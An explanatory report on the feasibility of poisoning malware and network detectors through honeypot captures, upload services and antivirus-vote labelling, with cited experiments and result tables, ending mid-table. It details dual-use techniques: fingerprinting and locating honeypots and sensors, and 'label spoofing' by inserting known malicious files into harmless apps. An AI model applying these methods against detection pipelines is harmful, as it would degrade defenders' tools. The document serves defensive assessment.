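# Poisoning detectors through honeypots and other sample collection: how feasible it is

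## What honeypots collect and how detectors learn from it

A honeypot is a decoy computer system with no legitimate users, which a defender connects to a network to record whoever attacks it. Security companies and researchers use the recordings for several purposes, including training detectors, which are programs that label a file, a message or a network flow as malicious or benign. Many detectors now learn to do this from examples, some of which come from honeypots. An attacker who knows this could try to poison a detector by sending a honeypot material designed to corrupt the detector's training. Whether this can work depends on what the honeypot stores and what happens to the sample afterwards.

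### What a honeypot records

*Enabling an Anatomic View to Investigate Honeypot Systems*, by Fan, Du and colleagues (2017), defines a honeypot as a decoy combined with a security program that quietly monitors it. The decoy can be any resource that an intruder might want. A vulnerable machine that nobody monitors is therefore only a decoy. The standard definition, by Spitzner, an early writer on the subject, is a resource whose value lies in its unauthorised use. Fan, Du and colleagues build on this definition but find that it describes a purpose more than a thing.

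Honeypots differ mainly in how much an intruder can do with them. A low-interaction honeypot is software that imitates a small part of an operating system's network behaviour. An intruder has no real system to take over, so the honeypot records only network activity, which consists of connections, packets and their contents. A medium-interaction honeypot also imitates an application's replies, which is enough to keep a remote login or web request going for a while and log the commands or messages the visitor sends. A high-interaction honeypot is a complete working machine that an intruder can fully compromise. It also records activity inside the system, including keystrokes, calls to the operating system and any tools the intruder installs. Its operator has to contain outgoing traffic so that the compromised machine does not attack others.

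Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a review of honeypots and large language models, that more realistic honeypots cost more money and add risk. Simple decoys are safe and quick to deploy but easy to recognise, while real systems convince more visitors but take more work to run. Some operators combine the two, using many cheap front ends that forward interesting connections to a few real machines.

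A sample can therefore be a connection record, a list of typed commands, a message such as a web request or a database query, or a file that an intruder dropped. Malware detectors train on the files, while detectors that watch networks and user sessions use the other records. Bridges and colleagues describe three groups that used such records. One trained classifiers on honeypot logs to separate high-impact from low-impact attacks, another derived filtering rules from unusual traffic, and the third stored attackers' commands and compared live users' commands against them. In the third design, captured commands serve as reference material for detection almost unchanged.

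Most of what honeypots receive is repetitive. In one deployment that Bridges and colleagues cite, simple scanning scripts made up 99.2% of all activity, and in two large datasets only 0.58% and 0.048% of connections led to a valid attack session after login. Operators also limit what their honeypots record. Fan and colleagues list systems that ignore further connections from an address after following its first few, or that store a given payload only the first time it appears.

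### From captured file to training set

A high-interaction honeypot can save a copy of a program that an intruder drops on it. Companies seldom publish what they do with the copy next, but *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) documents a full procedure for a research dataset of 3.2 million files. Those files came not from honeypots but from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. The later steps still show well enough what a captured file would go through.

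The first step is feature extraction, which turns the file into a row of numbers. For a Windows program, Joyce and colleagues compute 2,568 numbers describing properties such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, its header fields, the details of its digital signature and whether it contains telltale strings. The detector learns only from these numbers, so it cannot learn to distinguish two files that differ only in ways the features do not capture.

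Each collected file then needs a label. Joyce and colleagues labeled a file benign if no antivirus product flagged it on a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They discarded everything in between. A honeypot operator may simply label every capture malicious, reasoning that nobody had a legitimate reason to contact the machine.

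Joyce and colleagues then selected files at random from each week of collection until they had filled fixed quotas. The weekly quotas totaled 50,500 files, including 15,000 malicious and 15,000 benign programs of the common 32-bit Windows type. They skipped any file that closely resembled one already chosen from the same week, so a thousand slightly different copies of one program would not become a thousand training samples.

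A research dataset stops growing at some point, whereas a working detector takes in new samples for as long as it is in use. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, set out the cycle formally. At step *t* there is a labelled training set D(*t*), a detector trained on it, and a fresh batch of samples without labels. The detector scores every sample in the batch between 0 (surely benign) and 1 (surely malicious). Experts can examine only a few, so a selection rule picks those from which the detector stands to learn most, often the ones it is least sure about; call this set A(*t*). After a first round of retraining on the experts' answers, the updated detector scores the remaining samples and labels those it is very confident about by itself, which gives a second set, P(*t*). It leaves the doubtful ones out. The next training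 set is the union of all three:

D(*t*+1) = D(*t*) ∪ A(*t*) ∪ P(*t*)

In tests on Windows and Android malware, this scheme cut the experts' labelling work by up to 90% while performing nearly as well as retraining with every label supplied. Either a person or the detector itself labels each sample before the detector is retrained on it, and Minnei and colleagues warn that wrong automatic labels can propagate from one round to the next.

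Human analysts can end up labeling only a small share of the samples. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a study of Android malware detection, simulates an analyst who labels the 400 apps whose classification is least certain each month. Its dataset holds 224,965 apps from four years, or about 4,700 a month on average, so the analyst would label fewer than one in ten.

Some pipelines filter incoming files before training on them. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) models this ingestion filter as a function that labels each file benign or malicious, or gives it no label and keeps it out of training. The filter may set unlabeled files aside for a person to examine.

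The last step is retraining, for which operators either keep all past samples or use a sliding window that drops the oldest. A sliding window eventually removes a bad sample even if nobody notices it, but a full history keeps it until somebody finds it.

### Why the retraining never ends

An operator could avoid the exposure by training a detector only once, on files checked by hand, but the detector would become less accurate as malicious and benign software changed, a problem called concept drift. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) attributes drift in malware to new functions, new ways of disguising code and adaptation to new environments. A feature that identified malware last year may no longer do so. Some of the change is deliberate. According to *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection with language models,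 malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanners and revise them until no product raises an alarm.

Detectors lose accuracy over time, but how quickly is less certain. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared four types of model with and without retraining. The best model trained only once averaged 84% accuracy, while the worst model retrained on every new batch averaged 93%. It is believable that retraining helps, but the size of the gap deserves little weight. The models distinguished between families of Android malware, not between malware and harmless software. The training batches were also tiny, and the researchers tuned the models on the test data, which they acknowledge makes the results an upper bound rather than a realistic estimate.

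Joyce and colleagues report more reassuring results. They trained a detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the following 12 weeks, where it caught 94.5% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 1% of benign ones. It handled new versions of known malware well but did worse on families absent from the training data. On a combined score for catching malware without false alarms, where 1 is perfect, it got 0.90 for the new families and 0.997 for the test files as a whole. Some of that drop is an artefact, because the score falls when malware is rarer, and the test on new families had more than a hundred benign files for each malicious one while the full test had equal numbers. A detector can apparently go some weeks without an update, but it cannot learn about a new family without samples of it, which somebody has to collect from outside.

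### What poisoning is

Poisoning means placing samples in the training data so that the trained detector makes the errors the attacker wants. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack (the survey's term is "indiscriminate") makes the detector worse in general, often until it is unusable. A targeted attack changes the verdict on particular samples and leaves overall accuracy intact. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants samples that carry a chosen pattern, and the detector learns to associate that pattern with "benign" and lets through any malware that carries it. An operator who tracks overall accuracy has a fair chance of noticing an availability attack but may see no sign of the other two.

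Poisoning changes a detector by tampering with its training data. It differs from evasion, in which the attacker alters a malicious file until a trained detector lets it pass, without changing the detector.

In theory, the attacker's task is a pair of nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, the defender's learning algorithm finds the model with the smallest error on the training data, including the poison. The attacker's outer problem is to find the set of poisoned samples that makes the resulting model fail in the way most useful to the attacker. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) describe this standard formulation in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. It assumes that the attacker knows the whole system, picks the labels and sets the feature values almost freely. They concede that this is unrealistic but defend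 it as a worst case.

An attacker working through a honeypot has much less freedom, because they can send a file but can't set its label or the feature values the pipeline computes from it. Dolejš and colleagues point out that a set of feature values that would do great damage in training may not correspond to any working program, so the attacker has to start from real files and see what features they yield.

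A detector trained on malicious files labeled benign learns that their features are harmless, while harmless files labeled malicious lead it to raise false alarms. Correct-label poisoning uses samples whose labels are true but whose features mislead the detector. Paudice and colleagues give the example of spam, correctly labeled as spam, that is padded with words from ordinary mail. A filter retrained on it starts to block legitimate messages.

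Dolejš and colleagues tested poisoned samples with wrong labels and with correct ones. They slightly altered malicious Windows programs and added them to the training data labelled as benign. These samples made up 2.85% of the training set (the poisoning share). The retrained detector caught 86.0% of malware, down from 94.7%. False alarms also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, because a file now needed a higher score to be called malicious. The detector still ranked malicious files above benign ones about as well as before, so at least part of the drop in detection came from the higher cut-off. When the same kind of files were added with correct labels, performance stayed stable, though the researchers published no figures for that case.

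### Data written by the adversary

Fan and colleagues argue that because a honeypot has no production use, any traffic it receives is suspicious. This spares the defender from searching for a few attacks among millions of ordinary events, but it also makes the data hard to trust for training detectors, because they contain only what strangers chose to send. Most of the data in a company's own traffic come from people who have no interest in the detector, whereas a honeypot is designed to collect data from adversaries.

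Training detectors on honeypot samples usually does no harm. A criminal who sends a malicious program across the internet wants to infect machines, and the copy that reaches a honeypot is good evidence of what criminals are using. But a program sent in order to be collected can look the same in the record. Attackers can also tell many honeypots from real machines, which lets them avoid the honeypots or deliberately send them samples. Bridges and colleagues cite a study that found more than 19,000 honeypots through the default responses of common honeypot software.

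Being able to send a honeypot a file is a long way from being able to damage a detector, however. The attack is feasible only if every one of these conditions holds:

1. A collection channel captures the sample and keeps it. The honeypot is one such channel; upload services and user reports are others.
2. The sample receives a label that serves the attacker's aim.
3. It survives duplicate removal, ingestion filters and selection.
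4. Enough such samples arrive, early enough to be in the training set together.
5. The retrained detector errs in the way the attacker intended.
6. The result is worth more to the attacker than it cost, and more than an easier method such as evasion would have brought.

Poisoning fails if any one of these conditions fails, however well the others are met. An assessor can attach a probability to each. Experiments tend to test some of the conditions and assume the rest. Dolejš and colleagues, for instance, placed their altered programs directly in the incoming feed and, for the run that lowered detection, assumed that the pipeline would label them benign. That run therefore tested the fifth condition, with capture and a useful label taken as given.

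## Tracing every way into the training set

An assessor can list the collection channels by working backwards from the training set. For each group of samples, they ask which system delivered it and who outside the organisation could have put something into that system. If the samples came from another company's feed, they ask that company the same questions, and continue until each trail ends with someone the defenders do not control. A company that runs no honeypots may find that it trains on samples from a partner's honeypots.

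### The channels compared

A honeypot accepts whatever reaches its network address. Most of what arrives is hostile, but a person who mistypes an address can end up there too, according to *Stochastic Tools for Network Intrusion Detection* (Yu and Brooks, 2017). A spam trap does the same for e-mail. *An Analysis of Honeypots and their Impact as a Cyber Deception Tactic* (Zielinski and Kholidy, 2023) describes a fake mail server with invented addresses. Its operator scans the suspicious messages that arrive and can then block their senders on the real mail servers.

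Shared networks pool the records of many operators. *Mapping Internet Sensors With Probe Response Attacks* (Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon, 2005) studies one of them, the SANS Institute's Internet Storm Center. At the time, about 2,000 contributors, ranging from individuals to universities and corporations, were sending it their firewall and intrusion logs, typically once an hour. An attacker can put data into such a network by sending traffic to a contributor's machine, or by becoming a contributor and submitting invented records. Becoming a contributor is easier in some networks than in others. *Vulnerabilities of Passive Internet Threat Monitors* (Shinoda, Ikai and Itoh) distinguishes monitors whose institutions run every sensor themselves from monitors that rely on reports from the general public.

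Upload services require even less of an attacker. According to *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, a 2019 conference talk, antivirus vendors often train on feeds from VirusTotal and a similar company, ReversingLabs. The speakers consider these feeds an ideal route for poisoning because users submit most of the files. The experiments behind the talk used a research dataset, so they tested the effect of poisoned files in training but not whether an attacker's upload would reach a vendor's training set. That step is inferred from how the feeds work.

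The table lists the remaining channels. Its costs are rough estimates based on how each channel works, and an assessor should replace them with figures based on the actual pipeline's registration rules, quotas and prices.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What an extra identity costs | How much one sender can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own honeypots | Anyone who can reach the address | One more network address: low | Every distinct file or session the honeypot will store |
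| Shared honeypot networks | Anyone who can reach a sensor, and anyone the network admits as a contributor | A network address, or a membership | Little through one sensor, a great deal as a contributor |
| Spam traps | Anyone who sends mail to the trap's addresses | A new sender address: very low | As many messages as the server accepts |
| Public upload services | Anyone | An account or a network address: low | Many files, up to the service's quota |
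| Feeds exchanged between vendors | Nobody directly; anyone who can write to the channels behind the feed | The same as in the original channel | Whatever the supplying vendor passes on |
| Customer telemetry | Anyone who runs the product | A licence or trial, and a real or virtual machine: moderate | What one installation reports |
| User reports | Any user of the product or mail service | An account: low if free, higher inside a company | Few by hand, many with a script |
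| Decoys that imitate AI services | Anyone, or holders of an access key | A network address, or another key | As many prompts as the decoy records |

Network addresses are a weak form of identity. Bethencourt and colleagues wrote in 2005 that networks of some 2,500 hijacked home machines were not uncommon, and each machine has its own address. If a sensor only logs incoming packets, the sender can fake many addresses from a single machine by writing a false source address on each packet. But to deliver a file or hold a login session, the sender has to receive the honeypot's replies, so they need an address they can actually use.

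If a pipeline draws on upload feeds as well as honeypots, the upload feeds are probably the easier way in, because an attacker can submit a file directly without having to find a decoy. An attacker might still prefer the honeypot if its operator labels every capture malicious without checking.

### Decoys that imitate AI services

A newer kind of honeypot imitates the servers that run language models. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) built a set of these decoys in *InferD*. Some copy software that organisations install themselves, such as model servers and the databases where models look up text, and anyone who scans the internet can find them. Others copy the commercial interfaces of AI companies and require an access key, which a visitor may have stolen, guessed or found where the honeypot's operator planted it.

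Hammouchi and Lenzini designed the system for five kinds of visitor: scanners that send a few fixed requests and rarely return, those that catalogue exposed services, those that try out keys, those that send exploits for particular flaws, and automated agents that keep up a session of several steps. The agents are the rarest and most sophisticated. Such a decoy can hide among many real services. The researchers cite a survey of 320,102 publicly reachable language-model services, many of which required no login.

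The decoys do not run any model. They reply with prewritten answers and log any computation a visitor requests without carrying it out. They can therefore record prompts, descriptions of the tools a visitor wants a model to use, and attempts to write entries into a database, but not how a real model would have reacted. A visitor who asks a question with a checkable answer will notice that the decoy cannot reason. Hammouchi and Lenzini accept this because they expect few visitors to test for it. They decided against using a real model partly because visitors could manipulate it. During the first deployment, three sources sent a program for stealing cloud credentials, which the system stored without running.

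If a company trained a filter for hostile prompts on such records, the sender still would not choose the label but would have more control over the features than someone who plants a program. Almost any text is a valid prompt, whereas Dolejš and colleagues observed that many feature values that would do damage in training correspond to no working program.

Hammouchi and Lenzini also describe a recording fault that can affect any honeypot running in a software container, an isolated package that holds a program and everything it needs. With the standard network settings, the honeypot logs the address of the container's gateway instead of each visitor's address. No error appears and the dataset looks complete, but every sample seems to come from one sender, so a cap on samples per source would be useless.

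### Sending to everyone

An attacker who wants a sample to land in a honeypot can find out where the honeypots are, or can send the sample to so many addresses that some turn out to be honeypots. The second method is much like how ordinary malware spreads. According to *A Survey on Honeypot Software and Data Analysis* (Nawrocki, Wählisch and colleagues, 2016), worms and automated tools try to exploit every machine they can find. They therefore run into honeypots without looking for them.

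Suppose a defender has *H* honeypots at random places in the address space, and an attacker contacts a randomly chosen fraction *f* of all addresses. The chance of reaching at least one honeypot is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*H*

In spring 2024 Griffioen, of Delft University of Technology, and co-workers ran 278 decoy databases for 20 days. An attacker who contacted 1.1% of all addresses would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of that many honeypots and could expect to reach three. Contact on this scale takes few resources. For *Bitter Harvest* (2018), Vetterl and Clayton used a single machine at their university to send packets to 3.3 billion addresses, 78% of those under IPv4, the older internet protocol. The newer IPv6 has far too many addresses for anyone to try them all.

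A honeypot may not store a sample even when an attacker reaches it. If *s* is the chance that a contacted honeypot stores what the attacker sends, the expected number of stored copies is *f* × *H* × *s*. *s* may be close to zero where a honeypot imitates too little of a system to receive a file. In the database study, the 220 simple decoys recorded scanning and persistent password guessing, but only the 58 more elaborate ones revealed three types of exploitation. An operator can measure *s* by sending harmless marked files to their own honeypots and counting how many reach storage.

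An operator who keeps one copy of each payload gains only one sample from a file, even if someone sends it to a billion addresses. An attacker who needs a thousand samples in the training set must therefore send at least a thousand different files.

Every one of those files also goes to machines that are not honeypots. In Vetterl and Clayton's scans, about one in 7,400 of the machines that answered on the usual port for remote logins was a honeypot they could identify. For web servers, it was about one in 18,500. They could recognise only nine honeypot programs, so honeypots are more common than this, but a sender without a list of honeypots still exposes each file to many real machines and to other companies' honeypots, and any of their owners might notice it and investigate.

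### Finding the honeypots

Honeypot fingerprinting means recognising a honeypot from the way it responds. Many honeypots use software libraries to handle the basic network exchange, and these libraries behave slightly differently from genuine systems. Vetterl and Clayton sent millions of test messages to honeypots and genuine servers under their own control and measured how similar the replies were. For each of three protocols, they chose the message that best distinguished honeypots from genuine servers. They then scanned the internet twice for each protocol between September 2017 and January 2018. The second round found 7,605 honeypots at 6,125 addresses.

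They reported an error rate of 1.83% for remote-login honeypots, at the setting where the rates of misses and false alarms were equal. No public list of honeypots exists, so they had to score the method against their own closer inspection of the same replies. This makes the figure less independent than it looks, although a second test message gave matching results.

Operators had made their honeypots easier to recognise. In the first scan, 35% of the remote-login honeypots shared an identifying key with at least one other, so a visitor who recognised one could recognise the others with that key. In addition, 27% had not been updated for 31 months. The test messages left no meaningful entries in the honeypots' logs, so an operator would not learn that somebody had recognised a honeypot.

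Public catalogues are less reliable. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, listed all the honeypots found by Vetterl and Clayton as real systems. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) warns that scanners mistake some honeypots for industrial devices and vice versa.

Bethencourt and colleagues described another way to locate sensors, which works even if the sensors never reply. The attacker sends recognisable traffic to a large group of addresses and checks whether it appears in the sensor network's public statistics. If nothing appears, the group contains no sensors and the attacker can discard it. Otherwise, the attacker divides the group and tests each part the same way. The researchers simulated this using the 687,340 addresses that the Internet Storm Center actually monitored. Finding them all took just under 3 days with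 a connection of 384 megabits per second and almost 34 days at 1.5 megabits per second.

An attacker needs to know only some of the sensors to plant data, but nearly all of them to stay unseen. An attacker who is hiding can tolerate wrong entries on the list of sensors, since each rules out only one potential victim. In the simulation, the attacker with the slow connection found 73% of the sensors in less than 16 days, under half the time needed to find them all.

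Shinoda and colleagues tried the idea on a live monitor. They first used conference papers, handouts and web pages to narrow the likely position of one sensor to four small blocks of addresses. They then sent packets to a different block each hour, and a spike in the monitor's public graph showed which block contained the sensor. They repeated the test the next day and got the same result. They argue that monitors which report only to paying clients or members face the same danger, because such reports tend to spread.

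These two studies are more than twenty years old and concern networks that count traffic. Nearly all the Storm Center's logs recorded failed connection attempts, so an attacker who located its sensors could distort traffic statistics and any detector trained on them, but could not plant a malicious file. The studies still matter for malware detectors because Bethencourt and colleagues include captured payloads and signatures among the published details that can reveal a sensor. A sender could check a public list of captured files to see which of their own had arrived, and so learn whether the first condition for poisoning holds.

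Operators can make sensors harder to locate by publishing less. Scrambling the addresses in a report is not enough, because the attacker can read the signal from almost any other published detail. Bethencourt and colleagues suggest publishing only lists of the most common events, charging for queries, delaying reports, or discarding some of the logs at random. If a network discards four logs in five, it misses a single probe 80% of the time, and the attacker must send 20 probes to reduce the chance that it misses them all to about 1%. These measures also make the reports less useful to honest readers.

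In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that attack agents based on language models identified 19% of honeypots unaided and 97% when told the known signs, with a false alarm rate of 0.7% on real services. *StallGrid* (2026) cites work by Mladenov and colleagues in which the detection rate for industrial decoys reached 92% in some protocol categories. These results cover particular kinds of decoy or attacker, so they don't give the share of all deployed honeypots that an attacker could find today. The 97% applies to well-known honeypot programs whose signs other researchers had already published, and an operator can remove some of those signs. Bridges and colleagues cite experiments in which changing a honeypot's default banners, files and network services made it significantly harder to recognise.

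### Attackers who stay away

Most attackers who recognise a honeypot have good reason to leave. Zielinski and Kholidy observe that such attackers stop spending time and resources on it, and Vetterl and Clayton expect attackers to blacklist any honeypot they identify. An attacker who spots a decoy and avoids it gives the defender no signal, as *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) concedes of its own design.

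Evidence that attackers commonly avoid honeypots does little to rule out someone deliberately planting samples in them. Attackers avoid honeypots to keep their methods hidden, but someone planting samples wants the honeypot to record them, and could use the same list of addresses to find targets. Cordeiro and colleagues make a related point about research on fingerprinting, which has generally assumed that attackers disengage once they recognise a honeypot, although some could attack it instead.

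Avoidance does distort the training data, however. Let *p* be the share of real attacks that come from careful attackers, and *a* the fraction of honeypots these attackers recognise and avoid. If everyone else ignores the difference between honeypots and real machines, the careful group's share of the captures is

*p*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *pa*)

If careful attackers account for 10% of attacks and avoid 90% of honeypots, they supply about 1.1% of the captures. A detector trained on those captures alone would have few examples of their methods to learn from and would probably miss more of them. Bridges and colleagues describe another source of the same bias. Attackers are thought to try familiar methods before they risk a valuable new one on a machine that may be a decoy, so honeypots tend to collect the familiar methods.

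The size of the distortion depends on who attacks. Most honeypot traffic comes from automated scripts, and many of these do not check what they have reached, so the bias may be slight for mass-market malware. The company that maintains one of the honeypots in Vetterl and Clayton's study classed its detectability as a vulnerability, but added that the honeypot still served its purpose of catching Mirai, a botnet that made no attempt to recognise honeypots.

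*DICOMHawk* (2026) gives some idea of how much realism matters by comparing two decoys for medical imaging systems over 86 days. It reports that the more realistic decoy drew on average 47.52% more sessions a day than the simpler one when both ran in the cloud, and 18.35% more when both ran on a local network. These percentages come from small daily counts, between 1 and 19. Both decoys also recorded almost the same few commands, nine for the realistic one and eight for the other. Location made a larger difference than design, with each decoy receiving more than twice as many daily sessions on the local network as in the cloud.

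Shinoda and colleagues rightly say that evading sensors amounts to feeding them biased input, but this bias is different from poisoning, even when attackers intend to keep their samples out of a detector's training data. An attacker who withholds samples can only remove their own activity from the record, not add harmless files that train the detector to raise false alarms or plant the pattern for a backdoor. The missing samples may also turn up elsewhere, for instance when a victim uploads the file to a scanning service.

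Bias by omission and poisoning also need different remedies. An operator can reduce bias by omission by collecting from more kinds of source, improving or moving the decoys, and testing the detector on attacks from real incidents. Adding sources does not protect against poisoning, and a new source with open registration gives an attacker another way to plant samples. Ingestion filters can reject planted samples, but they don't correct bias by omission because they can't recover samples that were never collected.

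### What language models have changed

Language models could make honeypots more convincing by inventing replies to commands that have no scripted response. Bridges and colleagues find only incremental gains in real deployments so far, but they also find the tests poorly matched to the question. Most studies put the honeypot on the open internet, where it mainly meets scripts too simple to detect the difference, or show it to a few human testers, who are hard to fool. Bridges and colleagues think such honeypots would be most useful against attack agents that themselves run on language models, but these tests provide little evidence of how well they work there. Hammouchi and Lenzini mention one weakness that even a fluent honeypot cannot hide, which is that the time it takes to generate an answer varies, and a visitor can measure that.

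On the attackers' side, the jump from 19% to 97% in Cordeiro and colleagues' experiment came from information in the prompt. Both groups of agents used the same models and met nearly the same signs of a decoy, but the uninstructed group did not interpret them that way. The experiment shows that a language model can apply published knowledge about honeypots at scale, but it gives much less reason to think that the model would recognise an unfamiliar honeypot on its own.

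To determine whether language models have made distinct samples cheaper to produce, an assessor needs a price per file, which tests of recognition do not provide. The price should count only files that still run, differ enough to survive duplicate removal and have the features the attacker needs. Without that figure, an assessor should calculate the cost of an attack twice, once at today's price for altering a file by hand and once at a price near zero, and see whether the verdict changes.

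## Checking which label a planted sample receives

A detector cannot learn from a planted file until the pipeline has labelled it malicious or benign. The simplest labelling rule, and the honeypot operator's default, is to label every capture malicious without examining it.

The default label is correct for most captures, but an attacker can also use it to predict which label a planted sample will get, and that label helps with only some of an attacker's goals.

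| Attacker's aim | Training samples the attacker needs | Does the default label supply them? |
|---|---|---|
| More false alarms in general | Harmless files or traffic labelled malicious | Yes |
| A false alarm on one chosen program | Near-copies of that program labelled malicious | Yes |
| Missed malware in general | Malicious files labelled benign | No, they must enter through another channel |
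| A typical backdoor | Samples with the chosen pattern, labelled benign | No, they must enter through another channel |
| Correct-label poisoning with disguised malware | Real malware with features of ordinary software, labelled malicious | Yes, and the label is true |

To cause false alarms, an attacker only has to send ordinary software to a honeypot that will store it, but planting a backdoor requires access to the benign part of the training data, which usually comes from somewhere else. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers typically take benign Android apps from Google Play, which vets what it publishes, and benign Windows programs from Chocolatey, a moderated collection of software packages. An assessor worried about backdoors should therefore examine the source of the benign samples first, even if the pipeline gets all its malware from honeypots.

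### Votes by antivirus products

Many pipelines label files with a service such as VirusTotal instead of relying on the default label. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe this as common practice in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, a survey of attacks on detectors for Windows programs. The antivirus products behind such a service often give conflicting verdicts on a file, so some users trust one well-regarded product and others count votes.

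A voting rule needs two thresholds, *m* and *b*. The pipeline labels a file malicious if at least *m* products flag it, benign if at most *b* do, and discards it if the number falls in between. Joyce and colleagues set *m* at five and *b* at zero, and count the votes after at least 30 days.

The threshold *m* protects well against independent mistakes. If 62 products each wrongly flag 1% of harmless files, and their errors are independent, the chance that five or more flag a given harmless file is about 1 in 2,500. This calculation no longer holds if the products all react to the same thing inside the file, because a single cause then produces many votes.

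Under such a rule, getting malware labelled benign is much harder than getting a harmless file labelled malicious. The attacker has to mislead only five of about 70 products to get a harmless file labelled malicious, but has to get malware past all of them and keep it undetected for a month to have it labelled benign. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes one such case, a program for spying on Apple computers that someone uploaded to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. On 23 June, 32 days later, none of the service's static engines flagged it, although Apple's built-in scanner already recognised that exact file. A rule like the one Joyce and colleagues used would have labelled it benign.

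Checking honeypot captures against antivirus votes can therefore create a new weakness. If the pipeline relabels every unflagged capture as benign, malware that no antivirus product detects yet enters the benign data with a label the default rule would not have given it. The operator can avoid this by setting unflagged captures aside, but the detector then learns nothing from them until somebody examines them, and some will be the newest malware in the collection.

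Ling and colleagues considered it almost impossible for an attacker to manipulate a sample's label, because security companies usually combine the verdicts of several independent products. They therefore regarded attacks that don't change labels as the practical ones. Lan and colleagues, however, showed experimentally that an attacker can get a sample labelled malicious at will.

### Making harmless apps look malicious

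Lan and colleagues call their method label spoofing. It exploits the fact that antivirus products often recognise known malware by a signature, which can be a file's exact fingerprint, a distinctive string or a stretch of code that analysts have seen before. The researchers placed a small, well-known malicious file in a harmless Android app's resources, where apps keep images and page layouts. The file did not change what the app does, but a product that recognised it would flag the whole app.

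The targeted detectors ignore an app's resources and compute their features from its code and the permissions it requests, so the altered app has the same features as the original. If the altered app is labeled as malicious, a detector trained on it learns to treat an ordinary app's features as signs of malware.

To insert a file, the researchers had to unpack and rebuild each app, which worked for 20,284 of 20,769 harmless apps. They then altered the apps and uploaded a random sample of 160 to VirusTotal. Every one was flagged, on average by 13 of the 62 engines then available (standard deviation 2). A tool that derives a malware family from the engines' reports assigned each app to the family of the inserted file, so the attacker could choose the family as well as the label.

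To check whether repackaging alone triggered detections, the researchers submitted all 20,284 repackaged apps without the inserted file. No engine flagged any of them, which is strong evidence that the inserted files caused the detections.

Thirteen votes are well above a threshold of five, though fewer would count under a rule that admits only unrelated products. A higher threshold would stop some spoofed apps. Lan and colleagues required more than 20 detections when they chose the malicious files to insert, and the average altered app would not have met that threshold. But two apps that they altered as separate case studies would have passed, since 22 engines flagged each one. A threshold above 20 would also exclude genuine malware that few products recognise.

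They tested the method on a larger scale with antivirus products for phones, which they ran on emulated devices without internet access. Nine of the 14 products worked in this setup. The researchers managed to install 19,067 altered apps, and at least one product flagged each of them, but one detection out of nine would not satisfy most voting rules. The study also reports an average detection rate of 2% for this test. That figure cannot be a share of the nine products, because a single detection would already be 11%.

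It is debatable whether the engines made a mistake, since they correctly found a known malicious file and a vendor might see no reason to withdraw the detection. The label becomes harmful when a detector is trained on it using features that don't cover the inserted file. Lan and colleagues therefore suggest adding resource files to the features, so that the detector might connect the label with its real cause. They also suggest looking for samples with nearly identical features but opposite labels. The original app and its spoofed copy would form such a pair if the original is in the benign data.

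Vendors could also keep a list of legitimate apps identified by their digital signatures, since altering an app invalidates its signature. The list would cover only some apps.

Researchers uploaded the 160 samples, all Android apps, by hand. The test shows that an attacker can obtain a label through an upload service, but not whether a honeypot would capture such a file. An operator who labels every captured file malicious by default would mislabel a harmless one without any spoofing. Label spoofing matters for honeypots when the operator uses antivirus votes as confirmation, because a plain harmless program would get no votes and an altered one might get 13.

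### How the false labels changed detectors

Lan and colleagues published the final version of the study in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in March 2026. Its second half measures the damage to trained detectors. The researchers simulated these attacks and uploaded nothing more, to avoid contaminating public data. Spoofing leaves an app's features unchanged, so they only had to switch the labels of harmless apps already in the training data to malicious.

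They used about 20,000 malicious and 20,000 benign apps, collected between September 2022 and April 2023. They trained the models on a random 80% of the apps (about 32,000) and tested on the rest, repeating the split ten times. Three of the five models used Drebin features, which record an app's permissions, its calls to system functions and the network addresses in its code. These were a linear model, a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. The other two were random forests, which combine the outputs of many trees. One used MaMaDroid features, which describe how often one kind of system call follows another, and the other used MalScan features, which describe how an app's functions call each other.

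The table gives the true positive rate in percent, with the standard deviation over the ten runs. The poisoning share is a percentage of the whole training set, so 1% means 328 apps and 20% means 6,575, or about two in five of the benign apps.

| Model and features | False positive rate | No poison | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, Drebin | 0.1% | 60.1 ± 5.4 | 56.9 ± 5.9 | 55.1 ± 4.3 | 48.1 ± 8.4 | 39.7 ± 5.5 | 23.4 ± 5.0 |
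| Linear, Drebin | 1% | 92.4 ± 1.1 | 91.4 ± 1.0 | 90.7 ± 0.9 | 86.5 ± 3.3 | 74.6 ± 2.1 | 57.3 ± 1.6 |
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 0.1% | 85.2 ± 4.3 | 83.9 ± 6.8 | 81.9 ± 6.1 | 78.1 ± 6.5 | 76.8 ± 6.4 | 71.8 ± 8.2 |
| Boosted trees, Drebin | 1% | 96.5 ± 0.3 | 96.0 ± 0.4 | 95.7 ± 0.3 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 91.3 ± 0.7 |
| Neural network, Drebin | 0.1% | 54.9 ± 13.5 | 43.3 ± 13.5 | 29.2 ± 11.1 | 14.7 ± 6.4 | 6.2 ± 2.2 | 7.9 ± 8.8 |
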